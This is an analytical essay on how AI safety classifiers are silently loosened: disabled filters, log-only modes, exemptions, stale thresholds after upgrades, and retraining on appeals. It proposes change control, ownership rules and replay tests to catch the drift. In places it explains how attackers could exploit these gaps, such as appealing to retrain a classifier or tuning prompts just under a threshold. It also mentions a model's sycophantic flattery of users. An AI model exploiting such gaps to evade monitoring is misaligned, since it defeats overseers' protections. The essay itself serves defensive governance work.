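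On Slack, a workspace's owners and administrators can set the content safety filters for its AI features to "None". This turns off the filters against prompt attacks, hate speech and illegal activity, but leaves other protections, such as link screening, on. Slack offers the choice partly so that the filters don't block legitimate work, such as searches for security information. Choosing "None" is an ordinary decision if the administrator records the reason and a responsible manager agrees. But if an administrator chooses it to settle one colleague's complaint, everyone else may go on assuming that the filters are running.

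The number of people who can loosen a setting may also grow. From January 2026, Microsoft let users of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants, change the moderation level of their own prompts. In a notice reposted by the website itelio, Microsoft acknowledged that lower moderation carries more risk but told customers that "no action is required". Staff could therefore weaken the filters even if their company did nothing.

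This evidence shows that silent edits can happen, but not how often they do. No company is publicly known to have traced a classifier's failure to catch harmful content to an edited threshold, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

### Filters that log without blocking

An operator struggling with false positives can switch a classifier to logging only, as in shadow deployment. Azure customers can still get a filter's verdicts after disabling its blocking, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an unofficial guide, recommends this mode for jailbreak detection at insurance companies and lists "zero false positive blocking" as a benefit. However, this mode doesn't block real violations either, unless the customer's own software acts on the verdicts.

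Suppose a team switches a classifier from blocking to logging on a Friday to stop a flood of complaints, intending to switch it back on Monday. By Monday the complaints have stopped, and the engineer who made the change is busy with something else. The classifier still scores everything, so the flag rate hasn't changed and a chart of it looks normal. The log does record the flagged items that users received, so the operator can count them later. This scenario is plausible, but no AI developer has published an example of a temporary switch that became permanent.

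Developers can also weaken protection unintentionally by changing how a program displays replies. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores alongside a model's reply, but the scores don't block anything, so the developer's program has to check them before showing the reply. If the program streams the reply, showing each piece of text as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the whole reply is ready. If a developer turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster, users may therefore read a harmful reply before the program can withhold it.

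Protection can also lapse when the classifier fails. If OpenAI's moderation step can't finish, the program receives an error instead of scores. OpenAI's code samples stop at that point, but a program that checks only for a positive flag would find none and continue. Traffic that went unchecked during an outage would then look clean.

Designers can make a relaxed safety setting expire automatically. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a user who turns off harmful-content protection does so only for the current conversation. According to kurtsh (2026), in *INFO*, administrators control the option, which is meant for people such as police officers, social workers and medical staff. These users may have to turn the protection off repeatedly, which is tedious, but nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

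### Exemptions and uncovered products

Exemptions usually start with a real need. In a 2025 document on its safeguards, Anthropic says it gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. Projects end and people change jobs, but their exemptions may stay in place. Reviewers may have checked each exemption carefully while nobody was responsible for the total number.

The total affects the miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 4% of attacks, and 3% of all attacks come through exempt accounts, where nothing stops them. The system as a whole then misses

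0.97 × 4% + 3% ≈ 6.9%.

A test from an ordinary account would still find 4%. The trace is the list of exempt accounts, provided that a complete list exists.

Public documents show that exemptions exist, but not that they accumulate. Some evidence suggests that one supplier limits them. In the forum thread *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, Bell (2026) writes that Microsoft refused his application for looser filters because he was an "unmanaged" customer, and that it wasn't accepting applications for managed status. Such refusals keep down the number of exemptions, but a frustrated customer can still loosen the settings that don't require approval.

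New products create a similar gap if their developers assume that the existing classifier covers them. Microsoft notes that its content filtering isn't available for some types of model that customers can deploy through its platform. In September 2025, a customer asked how to attach a filter to an AI agent because he could find the option for an ordinary model but not for agents (Skytt, 2025, *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?*). A developer who assumed that the agent inherited the model's filter wouldn't have looked for the option.

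Protection can also weaken when a product gains a feature that its classifier doesn't fully cover. OpenAI's moderation model doesn't classify audio, and it can check images for only some kinds of harm. If a program sends it an image without text, it returns a score of 0 for hate, harassment, sexual content involving minors and other categories in which it doesn't support images. That 0 looks the same as a confident verdict that the image is safe. The response does include a field listing the types of input each score applies to, and the list is empty for an unsupported category. But a developer who has just added image uploads to a text-only product may never have had a reason to read that field.

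Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to prevent its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. The controls would address part of this problem.

### A new classifier under an old threshold

OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate over time. If a new version gives the same attacks lower scores, a fixed threshold will catch fewer of them.

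In this invented example, an operator uses a threshold of 0.8. The old version of the classifier scored a typical attack at 0.85, and the new version scores it at 0.75.

| | Old version, threshold 0.8 | New version, threshold 0.8 | New version, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | 90 | 70 | 94 |
| Legitimate requests flagged, of 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the new classifier catches more attacks and flags fewer legitimate requests than the old one. But if an operator leaves the threshold at 0.8, the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. False positives also fall by 80%, so the operator hears fewer complaints and has good reason to be pleased with an upgrade that the supplier described as more accurate.

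Something like this could have happened when OpenAI changed moderation models. OpenAI had warned in its earlier documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". It then announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely the content was to match a category. A developer who kept the same threshold after switching models would have been applying it to a different quantity, which could have made the filter looser or stricter. OpenAI hasn't said how to convert thresholds from one model to the other.

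Developers can protect themselves by naming a dated version of the classifier, such as the 26 September 2024 version listed in OpenAI's *Moderations*, instead of using the name that always points to the latest version. They then have to decide when to upgrade, and they miss improvements until they do. Developers who use the "latest" name may struggle to work out when the scores changed, because OpenAI's sample output identifies the model only as "latest". The best evidence is an archive of old scores, in which the average would shift on the day of the upgrade.

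### A new model behind the same classifier

Changing the guarded model can weaken protection even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks by itself and the classifier stops 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 attacks, 5 succeed. If the next model refuses only 80%, perhaps because its developer trained it to be more helpful, 10 succeed. The classifier's miss rate is still 5%, so its test results don't reveal the change.

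The new model may also write in ways that the classifier hasn't seen, such as using more technical language. A probe is even more vulnerable to a change of model, because the new model's activations may mean something different. A more capable model also makes each miss more harmful, so a threshold that was strict enough for last year's model may be too loose even if the classifier misses no more attacks than before.

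No developer appears to have published a measurement that isolates this effect. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 compared old and new models, but the safeguards changed too. To isolate it, an operator would have to run the same attacks on the whole system before and after changing only the model.

### When the supplier changes the default

A default matters most to developers who never set a threshold. Google's Gemini documentation once listed the default as "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A later version listed "Block none" as the general default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others. The adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A developer who relied on the default could therefore lose these filters by upgrading to a newer model, which may only require changing the model's name.

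The reply to the stubbed toe in the first section had a harassment score of 0.72, which is in the medium band, so the old default would have blocked it and today's default would let it through.

Google says the models are now safe enough for most uses without extra filters. If that is true of a particular product, the new model without filters may produce no more harmful replies than the old model with them, in which case upgrading doesn't weaken protection. Google also keeps some protections that developers can't turn off. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app-building platform Firebase, says these cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The filters now off by default mostly cover content like harassment and hate speech.

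Google publishes the default, but a developer who set up a product under the old one has no particular reason to read the page again. One user, NeonByteNomad, asked on Google's developer forum what the defaults now were and received a link to the documentation. Other guides may be out of date. TheNeuralBase's *Safety block* calls the default appropriate for an ordinary chatbot and describes it as blocking medium and above. A reader who kept the default on that advice with a current Gemini model would get no adjustable filtering.

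Google says that switching the filters off on its enterprise platform also stops them from returning metadata, so a developer who discovers the change later won't have old scores to show what the filters would have blocked.

### Retraining on appeals

Successful appeals supply labels only for false positives, so training the next classifier on them adds only examples of content that should have been allowed.

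Adding appealed requests to the training data also lowers the scores of requests that don't resemble them. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests, and it gives an attack a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is harmful. The developer then adds 200 legitimate requests from appeals. If these were typical of legitimate traffic, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate would divide the odds by 1.2, giving 3.3 to 1, or a score of 0.77, which is below a threshold of 0.8. After five rounds of 200 appeals, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the score 0.67.

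Appealed requests aren't typical, because the old classifier gave all of them high scores. The real effect would probably be larger among similar requests and smaller elsewhere. That is still a problem, because successful attacks often look like the legitimate requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. An attacker with a good cover story could also appeal and train the classifier to allow the next attempt.

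Nobody has published a case in which retraining on appeals weakened a safety classifier. The nearest evidence is Karne's experiment, in which a guard model caught fewer harmful requests after training on extra prompts that were safe but looked suspicious. Those prompts came from a benchmark, but like successful appeals, they were all examples of content the guard should allow. A developer can still use appeals if the training data also gains newly discovered attacks. Without those attacks, each retraining will reduce complaints and look like progress, even if the classifier is catching less harmful content.

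### Safeguards that tighten without notice

Changes of this kind can also make a system stricter. An earlier version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed jailbreak detection as off by default, but Microsoft now turns it on. On Google's enterprise platform, the default scoring method for the oldest models used only the probability of harm. For later models, Google says, the default blocks content when either the probability or the severity reaches the chosen level. A developer who kept the same setting could therefore see more blocks after upgrading to a later model.

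Both companies documented these defaults. It is harder to show that a supplier has tightened a filter without telling anyone. In *Safety settings 2025 Update?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user whose filters were off suspected Google of "quietly rewriting" the thresholds, but a participant found that the problem was the server and fixed it by switching to another one. The clearest case of a hidden restriction is Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development, and even that was disclosed in the system card.

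When people complain that a filter has become stricter, someone investigates, even if the complaints are mistaken, like those on the forum. Nobody is prompted to investigate when a filter becomes looser, so unnoticed changes probably leave systems looser on balance, even if suppliers tighten filters as often as they loosen them.

### How four small changes become a large one

Suppose a classifier misses 4% of attacks. Over a year, a developer edits a setting, leaves one product in logging mode, grants a batch of exemptions and upgrades the classifier without changing the threshold. Each change raises the miss rate by a quarter.

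| | Miss rate | Attacks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0% | 40 |
| After the edited setting | 5.0% | 50 |
| After the product in logging mode | 6.3% | 63 |
| After the exemptions | 7.8% | 78 |
| After the classifier upgrade | 9.8% | 98 |

Four successive 25% increases raise the miss rate from 4% to about 9.8% (4% × 1.25⁴). An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts then has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, up from 56%.

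A careful team could measure every step and still let this happen. If its rule is that no change may raise the miss rate by more than two percentage points, all four changes pass, because the largest adds just under two. The rule compares each version only with the one before, so by the end of the year nobody is comparing the current miss rate with the original 4%.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to accept this kind of drift. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design didn't allow for such damage. Because the shuttles came back safely, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and used each flight as part of the justification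 for the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting safely.

The same reasoning could lead a team to accept a miss rate of 5% because nothing terrible happened last quarter, and then to judge a later rate of 6.3% against that 5%. It could also explain why a temporary logging mode starts to seem normal, or why an exemption feels safe to renew after a year without incident.

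The comparison has limits. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals after a flight, and they discussed them in formal reviews. With most silent relaxations, nobody knows that anything has changed, so people have no deviation to get used to. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the flag had turned off the logs as well as the blocking. Vaughan's account fits better once someone has seen the problem and has to decide whether it is serious. The comparison also leaves out attackers, who can return to a gap they find and tell others about it.

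Anthropic's review found no clear misuse during eleven months without a biology filter. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, even though a finding like that can make a gap seem acceptable. According to The Next Web, it also said the discovery of the gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

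## Who may change a threshold: ownership and change control

A company can't tell an approved threshold change from an unapproved one until it has decided who can approve changes. The owner may be the team that runs the product, a safety or security team, or both, with a named person who decides when they disagree.

### Three ways to own a threshold

| | Product team | Safety or security team | Both, with a named person who decides |
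|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner sees | Complaints, cancellations and lost sales | Red-team results, new jailbreaks and reviewed misses | Both, if each team hands over its evidence |
| What earns the owner credit | Usage and revenue | A year without a serious incident | Whatever that person's own targets reward |
| How it tends to fail | Loosens a little after each complaint | Blocks too much, so other teams look for ways around it | Decides slowly, or always sides with the same team |

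No AI company is known to have published error rates under different arrangements, so the table is based on the incentives involved and on cases from other industries.

Those cases suggest that naming a safety team as the threshold's owner may change little. Meta's team for vetting advertisers had to work within a limit on lost revenue, and U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer deleted the references to alert caps from a presentation.

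A safety team that actually controls the threshold may never meet the programmer whose debugging session its classifier interrupts. Sales staff who can't get the threshold changed will ask for exemptions instead, and a long list of exemptions can do more damage than a slightly looser threshold.

Some companies try to avoid choosing an owner by making everyone responsible. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because safety was everyone's responsibility. thezvi thinks a company needs such a department, although the people who build the models should also treat safety as part of their job. When everyone is responsible for a threshold, no particular person has to explain why it was changed.

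Joint ownership with a named decider is probably the best of the three, because each team has half of the evidence. It needs a deputy for when the decider is away, and a rule that the threshold stays unchanged until someone decides. The decider's bonus also shouldn't depend on how much people use the product. That is hard to arrange at the top of a company, since a chief executive sees both kinds of evidence but is also responsible for revenue.

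### What counts as a change

The US standards agency NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of rules that federal agencies have to follow and other organisations can adopt. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces its rule on configuration change control. An organisation must determine and document which types of change it controls. It must then review each proposed change, approve or reject it after explicitly considering the effects on security and privacy, document the decision and keep a record.

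According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, the rule extends to configuration settings, operating procedures, and unscheduled or unauthorised changes. NIST wrote it for information systems in general, so a company that runs a safety classifier has to list for itself what the rule covers. If it lists only the threshold, people can weaken the protection in several other ways without asking anyone.

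| Change | What the request should show |
|---|---|
| Threshold number | How many attacks and legitimate requests score between the old and new thresholds |
| Exemption | Who gets it, for what work and until when, and how much traffic is now exempt in total |
| Coverage | Which products, users and types of input the classifier will stop scoring |
| Classifier version | Both error rates at the threshold that will go live, on the same test requests as the old version |
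| Policy wording | Misses counted under the old wording as well as the new |

The last row keeps the approver from mistaking a narrower policy for a better classifier. The count under the old wording shows how many more requests the system now answers, and the approver can then judge whether answering them is safe.

According to a 2025 Anthropic document on its safeguards, staff manually vet each user who gets access to a model without the usual classifiers. They check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Because these checks cover one applicant at a time, each exemption request should also give the running total of exemptions.

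ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, requires an organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. For example, a switch meant for a company's own staff might also end up covering outside contractors. The standard lets the organisation decide who approves which changes, and it doesn't set error rates.

### One request, from 0.70 to 0.80

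Suppose the team behind a coding assistant wants to raise the threshold of its cybersecurity classifier from 0.70 to 0.80. The service handles a million requests a day, 10 of them attacks, and the classifier has missed 5% of attacks since launch. It flags 2,000 requests a day at 0.70 and would flag 1,200 at 0.80.

UpGuard's *CM-3*, a security vendor's guide to the NIST rule, recommends that each change request record the change and its justification, an impact analysis, the decision and the reasons for it, a plan for making and reversing the change, and the results of checks afterwards. For a safety classifier, the impact analysis has to cover both false positives and false negatives.

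Both teams should agree on a limit for added misses before anyone runs a test, because a team that has already seen a good result for its customers will find reasons to accept a bad result for safety. Here, the limit is a miss rate 2 percentage points above the rate at launch, and the test has to show with 95% confidence that the new threshold stays within it. Measuring from launch prevents a series of small changes from each adding another 2 points.

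The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives manufacturers guidance on planning updates in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should include the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer can then make the changes its plan covers without a new marketing application, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's caution that its guidance documents are not legally enforceable.

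An AI company could borrow the idea by agreeing on a range for the threshold, the tests that any move within it must pass, and when a change request needs a full review. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA is an outside regulator, whereas a company can rewrite its own plan.

The change affects only requests that score between 0.70 and 0.80, which is 800 a day, so reviewers need to read requests from that band. If one miss counts as much as 999 false positives, the cut-off is again a harmful share of 0.1%. Reading 400 requests and finding none harmful would not be enough, because the true share could still be as high as 0.75%. Finding none in about 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%, and the band supplies that many requests in four days.

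To estimate how many more attacks the classifier would miss, the safety team runs its collection of attacks through it and counts those that score in the band. The team uses only attacks that the model answers when unguarded. In a first test, 2 of 200 attacks fall in the band, which suggests 1 extra percentage point of misses. The true figure could be about 3, above the agreed limit of 2, so the request fails. In a larger test, 12 of 1,000 attacks fall in the band. The estimate is now 1.2 points, with an upper bound of 1.9, just within the limit.

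At those rates, the looser threshold wrongly flags about 800 fewer legitimate requests a day and misses 0.12 more attacks, or roughly 6,700 fewer false positives for each additional miss. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the change is worthwhile. If attacks became ten times as common, the ratio would fall to about 670 and the same change would do more harm than good. A request to change the threshold should therefore state the base rate it assumes.

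Stored attacks may understate the added misses, because whoever wrote them was trying to score below 0.70. An attacker facing the new threshold can stop improving a prompt once it scores 0.79. The company should therefore run a new red-team test that gives testers equal time against each threshold and lets them adapt to what gets blocked. NIST's description of impact analysis, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, includes a risk assessment to decide whether a change needs additional controls. That assessment could usefully include a persistent attacker's chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 64% at a miss rate of 5% to 72% at 6.2%.

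A company that has published a safety case also has to recheck it when it changes a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on tests run at a threshold of 0.70, those tests no longer describe the system once the threshold is 0.80.

Someone outside the team requesting a threshold change should decide whether to approve it. Under the general rule on separation of duties in NIST's catalogue, an organisation identifies the duties that different people should hold and sets their access rights to match. The catalogue also has a stricter option for selected systems, dual authorisation, which achowdh8's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces. Two qualified people must approve and carry out a change to those systems, both are accountable for it, and the organisation should consider rotating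 the job to make collusion harder.

The software should enforce the limits on who may change a threshold. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* gives the NIST rule that only qualified and authorised people may access a system to begin a change. If any engineer can edit the threshold in a configuration file, an approval form can't prevent unapproved edits. A company with three employees can't set up separate departments, but it can require a second person to approve each edit.

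The approver also needs the power to refuse a request whose numbers look good. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model rather than a classifier, shows why. By OpenAI's account, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch.

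A red-teamer who says attacks have started to feel easy may have noticed something the test set doesn't contain. The approver doesn't have to accept every such hunch, but should delay the threshold change long enough for someone to write a test for the hunch.

**Shadow deployment.** grokify's *CM*, another copy of the NIST rules, includes an option to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live system. When only the threshold changes, the company can easily do much of this analysis by applying the new threshold of 0.80 to scores it has already recorded. Checking the replies is harder because the model may never have answered the blocked requests. The company can have the model answer a sample of them and show the replies only to reviewers, who then see what the looser threshold would release.

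The company could release the change in stages, applying 0.80 to 1% of accounts for two weeks, then to 10%, then to everyone. The first stage would catch blunders, such as moving a threshold in the wrong direction, and show whether legitimate users run into fewer blocks. It would provide almost no evidence about misses, because with 10 attacks a day across the whole service, 1% of accounts would see one or two attacks in two weeks, probably none of them in the band.

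The company should also assign accounts rather than individual requests to the looser setting. If each request had a 1% chance of getting the looser threshold, an attacker who sent the same prompt 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

The change request lists in advance the conditions for returning the threshold to 0.70. Reasonable conditions include a serious miss that scored between 0.70 and the new threshold, a sharp rise in attacks, or a new jailbreak that lowers scores. Whoever is on duty should be able to reverse the change without waiting for the approver.

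The approval also expires, perhaps after 90 days, and the threshold returns to 0.70 unless the team renews the request with new evidence. NIST's rule on configuration changes doesn't require an expiry date. The reason to add one is that attackers, the model and the traffic will all have changed by then.

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its records of changes. The company should keep its records of threshold changes permanently, including rejected requests. The files are small, and without them a later team can't add up the changes since launch. In this case the record would show that the service has used 1.2 of its 2 points, leaving 0.8 for the next request.

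### What AI developers' own rules require

The approval rules in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, cover changes to the policy itself but don't name anyone who has to approve a change to a single classifier. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change to the policy. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight of the company, and Anthropic publishes what changed.

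Some of the officer's duties come close to covering threshold changes. They include approving relevant decisions to deploy models and reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. The contract review could catch an exception that sales staff promised to a large customer. But Anthropic doesn't define "relevant", and raising a threshold on a model already on sale may not count as a deployment.

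The policy deals with safeguards mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. After describing a safeguard in a report, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This requirement doesn't cover temporary changes, though they can last longer than planned.

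When a change is reported only after it is made, the report may come months later. The Next Web notes that the report of 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August, so that report didn't have to cover the change, and the next one is due between mid-November and mid-February.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and the trust. The board and the trust need to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models (marginal risk). This extra scrutiny is sensible because "other models can already do this" is also an easy argument for loosening a threshold.

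Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, comes closest to setting a limit on added misses. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, and says that although the specifics may change, its measures will remain equally or more robust. Like the limit in the worked example, this compares each new version with a fixed starting point. The policy doesn't specify how to measure robustness, and the original classifiers guarded weaker models, for which each miss did less harm.

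The policy's table of dangerous capabilities also has no entry for cyberattacks, so the commitment doesn't cover the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic tightened in July 2026 and relaxed in September. thezvi found it odd that the August Risk Report left cyberattacks out of its main threats.

The policy's wording on who checks the reports has also changed. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to give comprehensive feedback on each Risk Report. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it will seek comprehensive internal feedback. The reviewers may be as independent as before, but the policy no longer requires them to be separate.

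Anthropic has described tighter controls elsewhere. In October 2024, it planned to require authorisation from several people for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to have its security team review infrastructure changes. The plans are still on its website, and Anthropic calls them non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). A similar requirement for classifier settings would be a small addition.

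GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The research organisation METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, judged that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section wasn't about classifiers, but the review shows what an approver from outside the team can contribute.

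At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends their level and type. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that it can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision. This resembles joint ownership with a final decider. The procedure is for deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether a later change to one threshold goes back to the group.

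OpenAI has a rule for loosening the framework itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might relax its requirements if a rival lab had already released a similarly dangerous model. According to AiNews, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, ensure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. Those would be good conditions for a classifier too. Anthropic, in contrast, has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost.

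These arrangements may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers who is responsible for managing risk and how the company updates and approves the framework. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation, but in August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it.

Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind generally releases a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. DeepMind then updates the safety case and the safeguards as threats change. Here too, the main decision comes at release, and the framework doesn't specify who approves a new classifier threshold.

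A company-wide framework can reasonably leave out individual settings, and all three companies may have internal rules that cover them. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, and the published rules wouldn't prevent an ordinary team from making the change in the worked example on its own.

### When a fix can't wait

In an emergency, the company can let the person on duty tighten a threshold first and explain later, so that the many steps of the process don't delay the response. This covers most emergencies, such as a published jailbreak, because they call for a stricter threshold. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic also prepared for jailbreaks that it couldn't patch immediately, by keeping the ability to adjust the model's prompting in the meantime.

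Thresholds less often need urgent loosening, but it does happen. Suppose a new version of the classifier goes live and blocks a fifth of all traffic. The on-duty engineer should restore the old version and its threshold. This needs no new approval, because someone has already approved that combination for the model the classifier protects. If that model has also changed, the old combination may be unsafe with it, and the engineer may have to restore the old model too or fall back to a weaker one.

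Emergency changes should also be recorded. An older version of the NIST rule, in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, explicitly includes them in the change-control process. A company could allow any emergency change for 48 hours and have the software notify the approver automatically, then undo the change unless the approver confirms it. Teams will be tempted to call ordinary requests emergencies, so the company should count how often each team does so.

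In the worked example, each week that an ordinary change request spends in review means another 5,600 wrongly blocked requests. A plan agreed in advance, like the FDA's, can shorten the wait because reviewers have already settled which tests to run and what result is good enough.

### Tighten at once, loosen only after review

Under the arrangement described so far, anyone on duty can tighten the threshold, but loosening it requires evidence and an approver. Whether this difference makes sense depends on how much harm results from a delay in tightening compared with a delay in loosening.

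If a new jailbreak raises the same service's miss rate from 5% to 50%, waiting two weeks to tighten the threshold lets through about 63 more attacks. If one miss is as bad as 999 false positives, those attacks do as much harm as nearly 63,000 wrongful blocks. Waiting two weeks to loosen the threshold to 0.80 causes about 11,200 wrongful blocks, less than a fifth as much harm. If a miss were only as bad as a false positive, as it may be for a filter that catches insults, the 63 misses would do far less harm than the 11,200 blocks. A company should therefore use the asymmetric rule for weapons and cyberattacks, but it should probably let an insult filter be tightened and loosened equally quickly.

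Even where the rule fits, thresholds can be tightened faster than reviewers can reverse the changes. Suppose a service has six alarms a year, each leading to a tightening that wrongly flags another 200 requests a day, and reviewers have time to reverse only two of the six. A classifier that started with 2,000 flags a day would have 3,600 after two years. Each tightening might have been right at the time, but some of the jailbreaks that prompted them will have stopped working or become harmless, and nobody is responsible for checking.

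Commercial pressure works against the tendency for restrictions to tighten and stay tight, and in the case of Fable 5 it may have been enough to overcome it. Anthropic's broad block on biology lasted about two months, as did the stricter cybersecurity classifier it introduced in July. But that pressure comes from customers a company wants to keep, so a group with little money or few members, such as speakers of a less common language, could stay under an outdated restriction for much longer.

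A ratchet can also make people reluctant to tighten a threshold. thezvi argues that, for safety rules generally, a company that can never loosen its rules can't risk making them strict. An engineer who knows that a stricter threshold will last for years may wait for more proof before setting it, even during an attack. thezvi also thinks that companies currently loosen their rules too readily, especially when a rule is about to block something they want to do. A company can take both points into account by requiring strong evidence for loosening while still scheduling a review.

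The simplest remedy is to give emergency tightenings an expiry date too. After, say, 30 days, the safety team would have to show that the stricter threshold still stops enough attacks to justify blocking the people it does. Letting it lapse automatically would be risky for the most dangerous harms, because a busy team could miss the deadline and loosen the threshold by accident. For those harms, the named person should have to make a decision by the deadline, and the strict setting should stay in place until they do. Requests to loosen a threshold should also have a deadline for an answer, so that a reviewer can't reject one by leaving it in the queue.

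## Detecting a quiet weakening, and what outsiders can require

Approval rules cover only changes that somebody proposes. Nobody files a request when an upgrade shifts the scores or a new product goes live without the classifier, so operators have to test the live system to find these changes.

### Replaying known attacks

The most direct test is to keep a collection of attacks, send them through the live service every week, and compare the share caught with the share caught at launch.

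Suppose the classifier caught 95% of attacks at launch, and the collection is a random sample of 400 attacks like those the service faces. The operator would expect 20 misses. If the catch rate had not changed, an alarm set to go off at 28 or more misses would still do so by chance in about 5% of tests. It would go off about 98% of the time if the true catch rate had fallen to 90%, but only about 23% of the time if it had fallen to 94%. Detecting smaller falls reliably takes far more attacks.

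| Catch rate falls from 95% to | Attacks needed for an 80% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 150 |
| 93% | 820 |
| 94% | 3,100 |
| 94.5% | 12,000 |

A test that would easily catch one large fall can therefore miss a series of small ones. With 400 attacks, a fall of half a percentage point sets off the alarm about 12% of the time, not much more often than when nothing has changed. Ten such falls add up to five points, and the team can mistake each one for noise unless it keeps comparing results with the 95% at launch. With that comparison, the alarm will almost certainly go off by the tenth fall.

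Operators can learn more from each attack by recording its score as well as whether the system blocked it. The attacks are the same every week, so a lower score on one of them means that something in the system has changed. If an upgrade cuts the average score from 0.85 to 0.80, a few dozen attacks may be enough to show it, even if they all still score above the threshold. This works best for a classifier that reads only requests. If the classifier also reads replies, its scores will vary slightly because the model words its replies differently each time, so the operator has to average several runs.

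Any fixed collection of attacks becomes outdated, because developers train new classifiers on it and attackers move on to other methods. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of attacks at first, and a year later catches 99% of the original attacks but only 80% of the attacks now in use. Replaying the collection would show a gain of four percentage points, even though protection had fallen by fifteen.

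The operator therefore needs a second collection, refilled every month with attacks from red-teamers and outside researchers and with misses found in review. A lower catch rate on these could mean that the classifier has weakened or that this month's attackers were better. Running the same attacks through a saved copy of the launch system helps to tell which. The people who train the classifier shouldn't see either collection, or the catch rates will soon reflect how well they have fitted the classifier to those particular examples.

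### Checking that the classifier is there

A replay test run from an ordinary customer account would have passed throughout the eleven months when Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biology filter. An operator can find such a gap by comparing, for each product, the number of exchanges the model answered with the number the classifier scored. If the model's servers record 10 million exchanges and the classifier records 9.4 million verdicts, 600,000 exchanges went unchecked, and the list of approved exemptions should account for all of them. The count of answered exchanges should come from the servers, because a list of products that someone maintains by hand may omit some.

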